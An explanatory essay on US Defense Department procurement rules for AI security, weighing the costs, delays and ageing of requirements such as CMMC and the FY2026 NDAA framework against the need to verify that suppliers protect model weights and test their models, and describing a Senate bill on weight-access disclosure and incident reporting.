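A buyer usually can't tell whether a bidder protects its model weights and tests its models. Two bidders may both say they do, and the one that has done neither can offer a lower price. A binding rule helps the honest bidder only if somebody checks compliance. The False Claims Act settlements suggest that signing a security clause is not enough to make a company follow it, although they don't show how many suppliers break their promises.

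This is also the best argument against relying on self-assessment for CMMC for long. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues that now is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

### Cost, delay and ageing rules

Security rules have fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, a supplier with 300 employees pays about $667 for each of them, while one with 30,000 pays less than $7. Some small suppliers would leave the market, so the department would have fewer companies to choose from. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* says that businesses' difficulty in meeting the existing standards was probably one reason for the CMMC pause. That difficulty is evidence that the rules burden suppliers, but also that they are needed, since companies that can't meet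 a basic standard are poorly protected.

Rules can also delay useful technology. Kraus notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy puts speed first, stating that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also creates a board to remove whatever slows AI adoption. The board could easily target a security rule that takes a year to satisfy. But the Pentagon also says it wants to use AI securely, so Kraus thinks it and Congress largely agree on cybersecurity, at least in principle.

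The third objection is that AI changes faster than procurement law. Some provisions of the Act can't take effect until procurement rules change, which can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Counting from when the Act took effect, suppliers might first see the new terms between December 2027 and December 2029. CMMC began in 2019, but the department didn't finish the rules until autumn 2025. The department still enforces the 2020 revision of the NIST standard, which predates the term "prompt injection", although NIST published a newer revision in 2024.

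Slow procedures are a good reason to keep technical details out of procurement rules, but a weaker reason to have no rules. A clause that requires a supplier to prevent unauthorized copying of the weights can stay the same for ten years. The department can list approved methods in a separate document that it updates more often.

### How the Act tries to balance them

Congress told the secretary to tailor the requirements narrowly to each technology and task, consult industry and academia, and reuse existing standards. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. The framework needs a plan with milestones, funding sources and ways to measure progress.

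These instructions could spare a small supplier from rules meant for a company that hosts the department's most capable models. But Congress left the hardest choices to the department: how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk, and who should check compliance. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Congress also set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. If the department puts speed first, it can therefore postpone both without breaking the law.

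*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a more exact proposal, an October 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to tell the department who can access their model weights and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. They would also have to report serious incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and important vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days.

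The threshold would leave out small suppliers such as the helicopter company, which would avoid much of the cost problem. The reporting deadlines would also go out of date slowly, because they don't depend on how a model works or how a thief copied it. But the department would still rely mostly on companies' own reports, which would leave out any theft a company hadn't noticed.
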